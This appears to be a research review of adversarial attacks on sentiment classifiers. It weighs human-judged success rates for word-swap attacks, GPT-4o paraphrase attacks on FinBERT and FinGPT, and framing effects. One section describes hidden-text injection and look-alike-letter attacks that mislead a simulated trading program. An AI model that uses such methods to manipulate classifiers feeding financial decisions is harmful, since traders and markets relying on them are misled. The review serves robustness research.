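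The valid success rates are probably somewhat too high. Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly 3, which is 7% or 8% of all the rated texts. If a proportional share of these were TextFooler's rewrites, counting them as failures would lower its valid success rate to about 85%. The rate would be lower still if, as seems likely, ambiguous texts were more common among the rewrites than among the originals. Each text also had only three or four raters. On the other hand, the raters' sentiment scores for the unaltered reviews correlated strongly with the original labels (r = 0.89), so they were clearly reading the texts. It is less certain that they did so when rating how natural each text sounded, since even unaltered reviews got widely varying scores.

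Readers were on average unsure whether TextFooler kept the meaning of IMDb reviews, but they found that it nearly always kept the sentiment. An example from Mozes and colleagues shows how both can be true. The reviewer is amazed that big stars would appear in "one of the dullest movies" ever. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier switched to positive. The substitution changed the meaning of the phrase, but the rest of the review was still there, and raters gave the altered version 1.0 for sentiment, the lowest possible score, compared with 1.9 for the original. The attack fails if it has to preserve meaning, but it succeeds against a sentiment classifier because the classifier misjudged an opinion that was clear to readers.

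If the task is to label overall sentiment, the relevant question is whether readers think the rewrite keeps the sentiment, and requiring it to keep the whole meaning excludes real model errors. The two studies don't measure the difference between these standards exactly, because Morris and colleagues attacked BERT, Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, and they used different samples of reviews. Nobody asked the same readers to judge both sentiment and meaning in the same rewrites, so it is unknown how many of the rewrites that lost their meaning would have kept their sentiment.

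### Two less favourable checks

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, also asked about meaning and got harsher ratings. Five annotators, all native speakers or certified at the highest level of English, scored pairs of texts from 1 to 4 for similarity of meaning and were told to ignore typos and bad grammar. A rewrite passed if its average score was at least 2.5. Herel and colleagues then estimated a "real" attack success rate, counting only changed predictions whose rewrites passed. For TextFooler, this rate was 41.5% on Rotten Tomatoes, down from an apparent 96.4%, and 7.2% on Yelp, down from 90.5%.

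Yelp also got the lowest meaning scores from Morris and colleagues' raters. By Jin and colleagues' averages, TextFooler changes about 21 words in a Yelp review, compared with 13 in an IMDb review and 3 in a Rotten Tomatoes sentence. The whole meaning seems unlikely to survive 21 changed words. However, the "real" rate is not a valid success rate in the sense used here. The annotators judged whether the meaning was similar, not whether the right answer had changed, so they might have rejected the "neatest" review.

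The second check is harder to reconcile with the 93%, because its raters did judge sentiment. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million flips from twelve attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers. Five crowdworkers rated each of 5,581 of the altered texts from 1 to 5, and a label counted as kept if the median rating was on the correct side of 3. Labels were kept in 81% of the abuse cases but in only about half of the sentiment cases. In one of the failures, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the automatic scoring counted the classifier's switch to positive as a success.

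Abusive comments may keep their meaning better than film reviews do, because a word swap often leaves the insult in place. TextFooler got one comment past a detector by changing "YOu moron" to "tu cretin", which is still an insult. A short film review may express its opinion in a single word, and if the attack replaces that word with its opposite, the rest of the sentence can't show readers what the original opinion was.

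That can't be the whole explanation, though. Asthana and colleagues found that TextFooler's flips kept their label in just 43% of cases on SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, and in 41% on IMDb, where Mozes and colleagues had found 93%. The lower figures may be unreliable. One of the twelve attacks, VIPER, replaces letters with others that look like them. A reader who can make out the words should find the same opinion as before, yet VIPER's labels survived in only 54% of cases on SST-2 and 35% on IMDb. Those losses must come from something else, such as text that was hard to read, hurried raters, or the rule that a median of exactly 3 counts as a lost label when the original was positive or negative. Asthana and colleagues also checked at most about 45 IMDb reviews per attack, so a figure like 41% could easily be off by ten points. And their raters saw only altered texts, so we can't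 tell how often they would have agreed with the labels of unaltered ones.

The following table compares the results for TextFooler. The last column is the product of the two before it, except for Herel and colleagues, who report that figure directly.

| Study | Texts | What readers judged | Apparent success | Share that passed | Success that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Rotten Tomatoes | sentiment | 96% | 92% | 88% |
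| Mozes and colleagues | IMDb | sentiment | 99% | 93% | 92% |
| Asthana and colleagues | SST-2 | sentiment | 94% | 43% | 40% |
| Asthana and colleagues | IMDb | sentiment | 51% | 41% | 21% |
| Herel and colleagues | Rotten Tomatoes | meaning | 96% | 43% | 42% |
| Herel and colleagues | Yelp | meaning | 91% | 8% | 7% |

Some of the variation comes from the attack rather than the readers. Asthana and colleagues allowed at most 500 queries per text, about as many as TextFooler needed on average in the study by Mozes and colleagues. This limit probably explains the low apparent success on IMDb. But the results of the two IMDb studies also differ by more than 50 points on how often a successful rewrite kept its sentiment. The higher figure deserves more weight because Mozes and colleagues tested their raters on unaltered reviews, and the ratings matched the labels. There is little basis for applying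 it to short reviews, for which the only support is Jin and colleagues' check of 100 sentences with two judges.

### Why the filters let bad swaps through

Chiang and Lee show why the filters can't replace human checks. They began with PWWS, which can choose an unsuitable word even though it takes its replacements from WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to speak well of something, and "commend" would be a fair replacement. "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, and WordNet lists "urge" under that sense. PWWS treats the two replacements as equally good, so it might change the sentence to "I highly urge it".

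Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT classifier that sorts news stories by topic. The attack method, PWWS, had replaced 26,600 words in these stories. Only 5,398 of the replacements (20.2%) were synonyms for the sense that the original word had in its sentence, while another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. In a story about a poisoned politician, for example, PWWS changed a scientist's analysis of his "blood" to an analysis of his "lineage".

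The count is imperfect because a program decided which sense each word had, and such programs make mistakes. Chiang and Lee also treat WordNet as the standard, although words that it doesn't list together can sometimes replace each other. A substitution that uses the wrong sense can also leave the correct label unchanged. The story about the politician's lineage is still world news, so the classifier that assigned it to another topic was still mistaken. The "neatest" film example has the same gap between meaning and label, which is probably wider in topic classification.

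TextFooler's word table is a worse source of synonyms than WordNet. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the table, on average only 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and about one was a synonym in the wrong sense. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word. The neighbours of "team" included "panels", "appliance" and "chore". The attack therefore relies on filters to remove bad substitutes, and Chiang and Lee tested three of them.

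The first compares the two words using a table that has a single entry for each word, whatever sentence it appears in, so it can't account for the word's sense. Chiang and Lee measured how well a similarity threshold separates synonyms that match the sense from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, which the table was designed to keep apart, but only 0.63 against synonyms for a different sense. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", which means it tended to rate these as more similar to the original word than synonyms that match the sense.

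The second filter compares the sentences, but it is poor at detecting reversed sentiment. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text with antonyms, the similarity score fell about as much as it did with synonyms. Even with random common words it stayed above roughly 0.80, while many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Herel and colleagues report that the Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly more than it gives "so good" and "so tasty". They attribute this to how such encoders are trained, which is largely by predicting text from the text around it, since "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts. Attacks that take their candidates from BERT face this problem twice, because BERT can propose an opposite that fits the sentence and the encoder can then accept it. One of BAE's successful attacks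 changed a viewer from "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole" to "satisfied".

Herel and colleagues built a replacement encoder from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, including film and Yelp reviews. It gives "so good" and "so bad" a similarity of 0.63, and "so good" and "so tasty" 0.95. With this filter, TextFooler's "real" success rate rose from 41.5% to 61.4% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 7.2% to 36.7% on Yelp. More than half of the apparent successes on Yelp still failed the human check, so the filter isn't good enough to trust alone. Training on labelled reviews also makes it partly a sentiment classifier. That suits the task, but the filter may share errors with the classifier under attack and approve rewrites because of them.

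The third is the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues added. Chiang and Lee took more than a thousand texts in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. The checker reported only 0.97 errors per text. High similarity thresholds favour other forms of the same word, and the grammar checker misses many of the resulting mistakes, so the strict version of TextFooler often just changes an ending. It turned a "recall vote" into a "recall voted" and the "world oil market" into "world oil marketed". Such rewrites are clumsy but hardly ever change the opinion a text expresses. The few flips that survive strict filtering on reviews, the 13.9%, are therefore mostly real classifier errors, and they reflect sensitivity to word endings more than a misunderstanding of synonyms.

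Bad swaps can also harm classifiers after the attack, because developers train on adversarial examples. The usual method gives each rewrite the label of its original. If "the acting is enthusiastic" is labeled "negative" because the original said "amateurish", the classifier learns something false. Jin and colleagues found that retraining BERT on TextFooler's examples raised its accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random starting points and found no significant gain in robustness. Adding 7,382 of TextFooler's examples slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding 825 from the strict version slightly raised it. Wrong labels would explain the difference, but Morris and colleagues did not test that explanation.

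## Paraphrases by language models that keep the sentiment

A language model can paraphrase whole sentences and follow an instruction to keep the sentiment. If the paraphrase does keep it and a classifier switches from a right answer to a wrong one, the classifier has made a mistake by any of the scoring rules above. Such attacks provide the strongest argument for counting paraphrases as adversarial successes. The clearest examples target financial news classifiers.

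Financial news suits these attacks because its labels depend mostly on facts. The Financial PhraseBank, a standard test set, consists of sentences from economic and company news. Its annotators judged whether each sentence would, from an investor's point of view, have a positive, negative or neutral influence on the stock price (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*). An investor who learns that profits rose from EUR 515 million to EUR 566 million should draw the same conclusion however the company words it.

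### GPT-4o against two financial classifiers

Leippold and Can Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to attack FinBERT and FinGPT, two language models specialised in financial text. The journal version appeared in 2026. Johnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a review of that version, describes how the attack works:

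1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, with instructions to preserve its meaning and facts.
2. A program measures how similar each paraphrase is to the original, once as GPT-4o represents the two sentences and once as the target classifier represents them. It divides the first number by the second. A high ratio marks a paraphrase that GPT-4o treats as nearly identical and the target treats as very different.
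3. GPT-4o checks whether the candidates with the highest ratios keep the sentiment of the original. The attack tries no more than three per sentence.

Leippold and Can Turetken call this a white-box attack, presumably because it uses the target's internal representation of each sentence. Johnsen calls it black-box because it doesn't need gradients, the detailed information about a model's weights that many attacks use. The results below come from Johnsen.

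| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank accuracy before the attack | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| PhraseBank accuracy after the attack | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Answers changed, PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Answers changed, Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties |
| Answers changed, SEntFiN (news headlines) | 50% | low forties |

FinBERT had been trained on the PhraseBank, so it lost about a quarter of its accuracy on rewordings of sentences it had already seen. Based on these figures, the attack success rate on the PhraseBank was at least 27% for FinBERT (26.2/97.2) and 21% for FinGPT.

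The larger numbers for the other two datasets are harder to interpret. In the master's thesis that introduced the attack, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), Can Türetken counts it as an advantage that the method needs no correct labels. But without them, we can't tell whether a flip replaced a right answer or a wrong one. Klement, in *tripping up sentiment indicators*, reports that the financial GPT model changed about 40% of its answers and lost about 20% of its accuracy on average. If accuracy fell by 20 points, at most 30 of the 40 points of changed answers went from right to wrong, because any more would have lowered accuracy further. On these rounded figures, at least a quarter of the flips were not new errors.

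Johnsen describes three kinds of sentence on which the classifiers fail. In the first, the paraphrase removes the word that gives the direction of a change, for instance by replacing "rose to" with "reached" and putting the earlier figure first. The numbers still show an increase, but the classifier relied on the verb. In Johnsen's main example, "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" becomes "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". The classifier switches from positive to neutral even though the new sentence contains both "increased" and "up", so reliance on the verb can't be the full explanation. The paraphrase omits "10 percent", but that follows from the two figures, so the facts are the same.

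In the second kind, a loss gets smaller. It is equally good news whether a company "narrowed its net loss" or its net loss "fell", but FinBERT's answer changes from positive to negative, apparently because "fell" usually comes with bad news. This is the clearest of the three mistakes, since no investor would think worse of the company because of the new verb.

The third involves a neutral forecast that sales will "be between" EUR 950 million and EUR 1 billion. If the paraphrase changes "be" to "fall", FinBERT classifies it as negative. The paraphrase is slightly ambiguous, since a hurried reader could think sales will drop by that amount. Anyone who knows the size of the company would reject that reading, but a more careful paraphraser would have avoided "fall".

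The two classifiers also make different mistakes. FinGPT mostly changes its answers to neutral. Under attack, 35% of its positive answers on the Twitter dataset and 36% on SEntFiN became neutral, while fewer than 11% became negative. FinBERT more often changes from positive to negative. Johnsen points out that such a reversal is worse for a trader, because it leads to the wrong trade, whereas a neutral answer only removes a signal. Flips to neutral need more human checking, because a paraphrase can easily make mildly good news sound neutral but seldom turns good news into bad news by accident. FinGPT's flips are therefore more likely to be correct responses to a weaker sentence.

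### Who confirms that the sentiment stayed the same

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the attack as a disagreement between two models. One model, the proxy, measures whether a paraphrase still has the same meaning. The other is the target. Each represents a sentence as a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space, and a paraphrase moves both points. For a small change of wording u, the target's point moves by a squared distance of uᵀAu and the proxy's by uᵀBu, where the matrices A and B describe how sensitive the two models are to changes near that sentence. The "attackability index" of the sentence is the largest ratio that any change can achieve:

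λ* = max (uᵀAu / uᵀBu)

If the attacker may move the proxy's point by at most η, the target's point can move by up to η√λ*. With η = 0.1 and λ* = 9, that is 0.3. If the sentence lies 0.2 from the boundary between "positive" and "negative", a paraphrase that moves the point towards the boundary may change the classifier's output.

This formula does not include readers' judgments. A high index can mean that the target's output shifts too much after a harmless change, but it can equally mean that the proxy fails to register a change that matters. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that the ratio has no upper limit if some change moves the target's point but not the proxy's. If a proxy could not detect tone at all, any classifier that could would therefore appear infinitely vulnerable. Real proxies are better than that, but the encoder that could barely distinguish "so good" from "so bad" is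 only slightly better.

GPT-4o's sentiment check is meant to reject paraphrases that change the sentiment, but even a check that is accurate overall can leave many false successes. The attack selects paraphrases that change the classifier's answer, and those that changed the sentiment are more likely to do so. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 paraphrases changed the sentiment, and that GPT-4o wrongly approves 10 of these along with all 950 good ones. Only about 1% of the approved paraphrases are bad. If the classifier correctly changes its answer on all 10 bad ones and wrongly changes it on 38 (4%) of the good ones, then 10 of the 48 apparent successes, or 21%, are false. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases, so if it misses a shade of meaning when writing, it may well miss it again when checking.

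Neither the abstract of the working paper nor Johnsen's review mentions a check by human readers. Johnsen writes that any finance professional would read the two profit sentences as the same statement. That is surely true of this pair, but it doesn't show whether the other pairs also match. The 27% is therefore an attack success rate, and the valid success rate is unknown. This omission is common. For example, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, require in their definition that a human would still give the original label, but they evaluate their word-swapping attack with six automatic measures.

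Roth and colleagues did ask people about a similar attack on the same kind of text. They started with a paraphrasing program based on T5, a language model much smaller than GPT-4o, and trained it by trial and error to fool a sentiment classifier. The reward was higher the more a paraphrase lowered the classifier's confidence in the right label, but it was zero if automatic filters flagged the paraphrase as contradicting the original, differing too much from it in meaning or length, or being ungrammatical. The trained program then wrote 48 paraphrases of each test sentence, and the attack counted as successful if at least one passed the filters and fooled the classifier.

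Three of the researchers judged rewrites of 41 PhraseBank sentences without knowing which system had produced each one. The rewrites came from the trained attacker, the same paraphraser before training, and a word-level attack. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Attacker | Apparent success | Flips that kept the label | Rough valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 13% | 100% | 13% |
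| Paraphraser after training | 80% | 59% | 47% |
| Best word-level attack | 91% | 50% | 46% |

The products are approximate, and the true valid rates could be higher, because the judges rated several rewrites per sentence and an attacker needs only one that works. The 100% comes from only 18 sentences. Even so, training the paraphraser to fool the classifier made it much worse at preserving the sentiment, although one of its filters was meant to prevent this.

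During training, the program learned to soften sentences by adding "however" or "nonetheless", and Roth and colleagues had to forbid this. It then softened film reviews in other ways. One rewrite of a complaint about "unlikable characters" and a film's "quirky hipness" ended with "but there is something", which hints at praise. In another, the unlikable characters "may even have" a self-conscious hipness, and the complaint has nearly disappeared. A program rewarded for flipping the classifier's label will change the sentiment whenever the filters allow it.

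One financial example is more defensible. In the original, net sales "decreased" to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million. In the rewrite, they "were limited to" EUR 49.8 million, and the classifier's answer changed from negative to neutral. The wording is milder, but the figures still show a fall of 17%, so an investor should still call it negative. This makes the rewrite a successful attack on a financial news classifier. Some of the other rewrites shorten the earlier figure to "EUR 59", which changes the facts.

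### Whether a model can keep the sentiment when asked

Language models also change the sentiment of texts when no attack is involved. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases on average, and nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. For news interviews, a positive original got a negative summary in at most 0.1% of cases.

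Some of these changes are probably errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. When Alessa and colleagues compared its labels with the star ratings of 500 reviews, it was right 92% of the time. If it makes independent mistakes on 8% of originals and 8% of summaries, it will be wrong about exactly one of the two in about 15% of cases. Three of the four models had rates between 14.5% and 16.0% on Amazon reviews, so the judge's mistakes could account for almost all of their apparent changes. But it probably misreads many reviews and their summaries in the same way, so more of the changes may be real. The fourth model, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, changed the label in 34.5% of cases, which is too many for the judge's mistakes to explain.

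Unlike a paraphrase, a summary also has to leave things out. One reviewer called a tablet "fun, useful" and still enjoyed it most of the time, but was returning it. The summary kept the complaints and the return but dropped most of the praise, and the label changed from neutral to negative. A paraphrase of the full review would be less likely to change the label.

Alessa and colleagues tried a prompt that asked three of the models to preserve the sentiment, but it did little to help. On Amazon reviews, the rate of changed labels fell from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3-mini, but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for one Llama model and from 14.9% to 24.0% for another. These are small models from 2024 at the latest, and GPT-4o may well follow the instruction better, but including the instruction in an attack's prompt is not evidence that the sentiment survived.

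### Ordinary paraphrase and the search for a bad one

The attack on FinBERT chose the most promising of 25 paraphrases, so its success shows that a harmful paraphrase exists and that an attacker can find it. Results like this don't show how often a typical paraphrase causes an error, which is what a developer needs to know if editors or writing assistants are expected to reword some of the input.

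Roth and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded on 72% to 88% of PhraseBank sentences, and their untrained paraphraser on 11% to 21%, depending on how the text was generated. Even the lower range overstates the effect of ordinary rewording, because it counts a success if the classifier mislabels any one of 48 paraphrases. If the 48 attempts were independent, a success rate of 13% would mean that each had about a 0.3% chance of success. Many are near copies of each other, so they are not independent and the true average is probably higher, though likely still far below 13%.

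Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that a successful search is stronger evidence than a failed one. A single valid flip proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that sentence, but 25 failed paraphrases don't show that it is robust there unless they cover the possible rewordings closely enough.

A single ordinary paraphrase can even have a positive effect. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) had two small language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-E4B, each paraphrase 5,000 Yelp reviews once, with instructions to keep the exact polarity and the key points. Shroff then ran two sentiment classifiers, VADER and a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets, on the originals and the paraphrases.

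| Classifier | Original reviews | Qwen's paraphrases | Gemma's paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82.2% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| VADER | 70.1% | 73.4% | 68.4% |

RoBERTa gave a different answer to 573 of Qwen's paraphrases, so the attack's success rate would be 11.5% if every changed answer counted as a success. But RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 5.8 points, or 290 reviews, so it must have corrected at least three old errors for every new one it made. At most about 3.5% of the reviews it originally classified correctly became errors, compared with at least 27% for FinBERT under a deliberate search. This comparison is rough because the classifiers and texts differ.

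Shroff's explanation is that the paraphrases are shorter and more conventional than the long, idiosyncratic Yelp reviews, and so closer to the tweets that RoBERTa had learned from. The paraphrasing models may instead have made mixed reviews more clearly positive or negative, in which case RoBERTa would do better because the tone had changed. RoBERTa could answer "neutral", which always counted as wrong because every Yelp review in the set was labeled positive or negative. Shroff reports no human check of the paraphrases, so both explanations remain open. VADER scored lower on Gemma's paraphrases, so rewording does not help every classifier.

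The difference between searched and ordinary paraphrase may also explain why two results seem to contradict each other. In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) used GPT-3 to reword financial sentences so that word lists would misjudge them. The attack succeeded on close to 99% of the negative sentences in the PhraseBank, but models like BERT held up well. A year later, Leippold and Can Turetken got FinBERT to fail on many sentences from the same dataset. They chose rewrites by how differently FinBERT represented them, whereas the earlier rewrites were meant to defeat word lists and so were more or less ordinary paraphrases for BERT.

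A 99% success rate against word lists is also less impressive than it sounds, because the attacker only has to avoid the listed words. If "The company made a loss of EUR 5 million" becomes "the company's costs exceeded its revenue by EUR 5 million", a list that contains "loss" finds nothing negative. The second version is also more neutral in tone, so, as with "let go", the list misses the bad news but arguably gets the tone right, if only by luck. BERT-type models still recognised the sentences as negative, which suggests that Leippold's rewrites kept most of the bad news recognisable but doesn't show that readers would have found them as harsh as the originals.

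### Edits that readers cannot see

An attacker can avoid the dispute about tone by leaving the visible text unchanged. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, simulated a trading program that used FinBERT to score headlines about ten large American companies over 14 months. In one attack, they added the words "losses and layoffs" to a headline in web page code that browsers do not display. FinBERT read the hidden words, and its answer switched between positive and negative on 65.6% of headlines. Attacking one company's headlines on a single day lowered the program's final return from 19.2% by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

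In the other attack, Rizvani and colleagues replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. On 99.1% of headlines, the program no longer identified the company in the news. The sentiment scores hardly changed in the examples they print, so this attack worked without causing a sentiment error.

Readers see the same headline before and after both attacks, so nobody can object that the tone changed. This resembles the panda picture more closely than any paraphrase does. But the hidden-text attack is weak evidence of how well FinBERT understands language, because a person who saw the full text FinBERT received, with its mentions of losses and layoffs, might also call it negative. The mistake lies in the software that passed on words no reader could see. A developer can fix that by removing hidden text before classification, but there is no such simple fix for FinBERT's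 errors about shrinking losses.

The attacks also require different kinds of access. To use hidden text, somebody must tamper with the headline before a hedge fund receives it, and Klement doubts that outsiders could easily do this because the text comes from official news feeds. A company can use a paraphrase without such access because it chooses the wording of its own announcements.

### Stronger classifiers

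FinBERT and the other classifiers in these paraphrase experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Johnsen argues that the most capable models actually read, while models like FinBERT match patterns, but does not test the more capable models on the paraphrases. Rizvani and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only with hidden text and look-alike letters. No 2026 study appears to use paraphrases to attack the strongest current models as sentiment classifiers. It is reasonable to expect these models to classify "net loss fell" correctly, but nobody seems to have measured how often a determined search would still find a paraphrase that changes their classification.

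The method used on FinBERT would be hard to apply to models like GPT-4o because it depends on a judge more reliable than the target. If GPT-4o attacked itself, its two similarity scores would be identical and every ratio would be 1. A paraphrase would also have to pass GPT-4o's check that the sentiment was unchanged and then make GPT-4o report a changed sentiment. Any paraphrase that did both would show that GPT-4o answered two prompts inconsistently, but not which answer was right. No better automatic judge exists for the strongest models, so people have to supply the labels.

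Researchers on neighbouring tasks already have people check the paraphrases. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares how well three language models and human attackers can change a deception classifier's answer. The models could paraphrase a statement up to ten times, with the classifier's feedback after each attempt, and human raters then judged the results. For *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), annotators checked whether 690 claims kept their true or false label after a model rewrote them with 23 persuasion techniques. The researchers kept only the fifteen techniques that preserved the label in more than 80% of cases. With those, 90.22% of the rewrites kept their label, and most of the others became ambiguous. Whether a claim is true depends only on its literal content,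 so rewrites that must also preserve an attitude would probably fail the check more often.

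## Changes of tone when the task is to judge sentiment

If someone softens "terrible" to "disappointing" and a sentiment classifier switches from "negative" to "neutral", the switch may be an error, or it may be a correct response to a change in tone that any reader would notice. Of the four positions on success, the one based on labels suits this case best, because it makes success depend on whether readers still give the softened text its old label. They often don't, because wording affects people's judgments even when the facts stay the same.

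### Lean beef and fat beef

Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, had consumers rate ground beef described as either "75% lean" or "25% fat". The descriptions are equivalent, but people rated the "lean" beef more favourably. *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of such experiments by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reports that they judged it less greasy, higher in quality and better tasting. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a systematic difference in how people respond to two descriptions of the same thing.

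The label had less effect when people tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth suggest that people average the information they have, so tasting the beef weakens the label's influence. Similarly, the rest of a film review outweighed TextFooler's change of "dullest" to "neatest".

A classifier that scores "75% lean" slightly higher than "25% fat" therefore responds as people do. But the consumers were rating the beef, whereas sentiment annotators usually rate the text. Someone can recognise "75% lean" as the more flattering description without thinking the meat is any better.

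Flusberg and colleagues also describe a common distinction between equivalency framing and emphasis framing. In equivalency framing, as with the beef, the two versions have the same literal meaning and differ only in tone. In emphasis framing, the writer stresses one interpretation over another, which changes more than the tone. For example, one experiment presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of either free speech or public safety. Most of the rewrites that researchers have collected for language models are closer to emphasis framing, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has responded to tone or to content.

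### Positive reframing

Ziems, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*, sought to make texts more positive without contradicting them. They contrast this with sentiment transfer, an older task in which a program reverses the opinion, for example by changing "this was a bland dish" to "this was a tasty dish", which changes a fact about the food. Their dataset has 8,349 pairs, each with a tweet tagged #stressed and a crowdworker's more positive version. The workers could combine six strategies. They used optimism in 49% of the pairs and "neutralizing", which replaces negative words with neutral ones, in 36%.

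The strategies affect the reference label differently. The last column of this table gives an estimate of how most readers would describe the writer's attitude in the new version.

| Strategy | Original | Reframed version | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralizing | Wendy's customer service is terrible | Wendy's customer service could use some improvement | negative but milder, or neutral |
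| Self-affirmation | this was a bland dish | I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one | negative about the dish |
| Growth mindset | I'm such a lazy procrastinator | I'm determined to learn better time management | positive |

The second row is the most interesting for attacks. The new sentence contains "tastier" and some pride in the writer's own cooking, but it still implies that the dish was disappointing. A classifier meant to judge the opinion of the dish is wrong if it changes its answer to "positive". In the third row, the same change would be correct. It would therefore be unfair to score a model on this dataset by giving every rewrite its original label or by assuming that every label has changed.

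The dataset alone doesn't determine the correct sentiment labels. The workers scored how positive each text was before and after rewriting, but they were judging their own rewrites, so their scores aren't independent. Ziems and colleagues also had three raters score a sample of 50 rewrites from 1 to 5. The human rewrites averaged 3.82 for positivity and 3.80 for preserving the meaning. The meaning score is less impressive than it looks, because a randomly chosen rewrite of a different tweet still scored 2.79 on that measure.

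TextBlob, an automatic sentiment scorer with a scale from −1 to +1, rated the human rewrites 0.35 higher than the originals on average. The researchers had kept only tweets that TextBlob scored below zero, so a shift that large would move many of them from negative to positive. Most of those changes would probably be correct, since the researchers had asked for more positive versions.

Programs are less consistent than people at this task. Ziems and colleagues checked 100 outputs of their best model and found that 26 hardly changed the text, as when "I hate it" became "I don't like it". Another 9 contradicted the original. In one of these, a student called a maths class "impossible to pass", but in the model's version the student knew they could pass it. Anyone using such a model to test a classifier would have to remove the contradictions and get new labels for the rest.

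In *Change My Frame*, Martínez Peguero and Watanabe (2024) define reframing as a change of perspective that is compatible with the original but often introduces new content. They collected 32,306 pairs of posts and replies from a Reddit forum where people ask to have their minds changed, and they conclude that surface similarity measures are inadequate for judging such rewrites. A reply can share few words with a post and still be compatible with it, so the similarity filters that attacks use would reject many good reframings.

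### New connotations for the same facts

A stricter approach is to replace only a few loaded words. Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan (2021), in *ENTRUST*, built a system that changes an argument's connotation (the associations its words carry) but keeps its denotation (the facts). They trace the distinction to Frege's sense and reference, though it is closer to his idea of colouring. To show that connotation matters, they cite an American poll in which 20% of people favoured more spending on "welfare" but 65% said the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor".

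To get training data, Chakrabarty and colleagues took about 300,000 arguments from the same Reddit forum and had a language model replace emotional words with words that have different emotional associations. They trained a second model to restore the original words, given a tag naming the emotion those words convey. When this model receives a new argument and the tag "trust", it proposes several versions with more trustworthy wording. A third model estimates how well each version follows from the original, and the system keeps the one with the best score. Without this check, the system once replaced "soft power", which means influence through culture and diplomacy, with "military strength". With the check, it chose "diplomatic communication".

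Crowdworkers rated the rewrites from 1 to 5. On arguments that appealed to fear, the fear rating fell from 3.36 to 2.39. On arguments with partisan wording, trust rose only from 3.24 to 3.52. Preservation of meaning averaged 3.30, compared with 3.63 for rewrites by two human experts. Raters were told to penalise a rewrite that gained trust by changing the meaning, so the trust and fear scores reflect preservation of meaning as well as tone.

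Neither score is a sentiment label, but the examples show that the right label for a paraphrase depends on what the classifier is asked to judge, as with the forty workers. In one argument, a "dire" moment that calls for the "defense" of free speech becomes a "crucial" moment that calls for its "support". The writer favours free speech in both versions, so a classifier that judges the attitude to free speech should not change its answer, but one that judges the negativity of the language probably should, because the new wording is less alarming.

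In other examples, the paraphrase changes the facts. The system changed "territorial claims" in the Arctic to "sovereign competence", which makes a disputable claim sound settled. It also changed the "targeted killing" of people linked to terrorism to their "extrajudicial execution", which is no more reassuring and arguably adds an accusation. There is also some disagreement about which words share a denotation. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" do. Flusberg and colleagues treat the similar contrast between "illegal aliens" and "noncitizens" as emphasis framing, in which the versions are logically distinct. A noncitizen can be in the country legally.

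### What WildFrame measures

Unlike the other two, WildFrame has sentiment labels from several independent readers for every rewrite. Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) present the dataset in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*. It starts from 1,000 statements in Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative. GPT-4 added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each statement and left the original words unchanged. Five crowdworkers then judged whether the result was positive or negative overall. The score for each statement, from 0 to 5, is the number of workers whose judgment matched the sentiment of the added clause.

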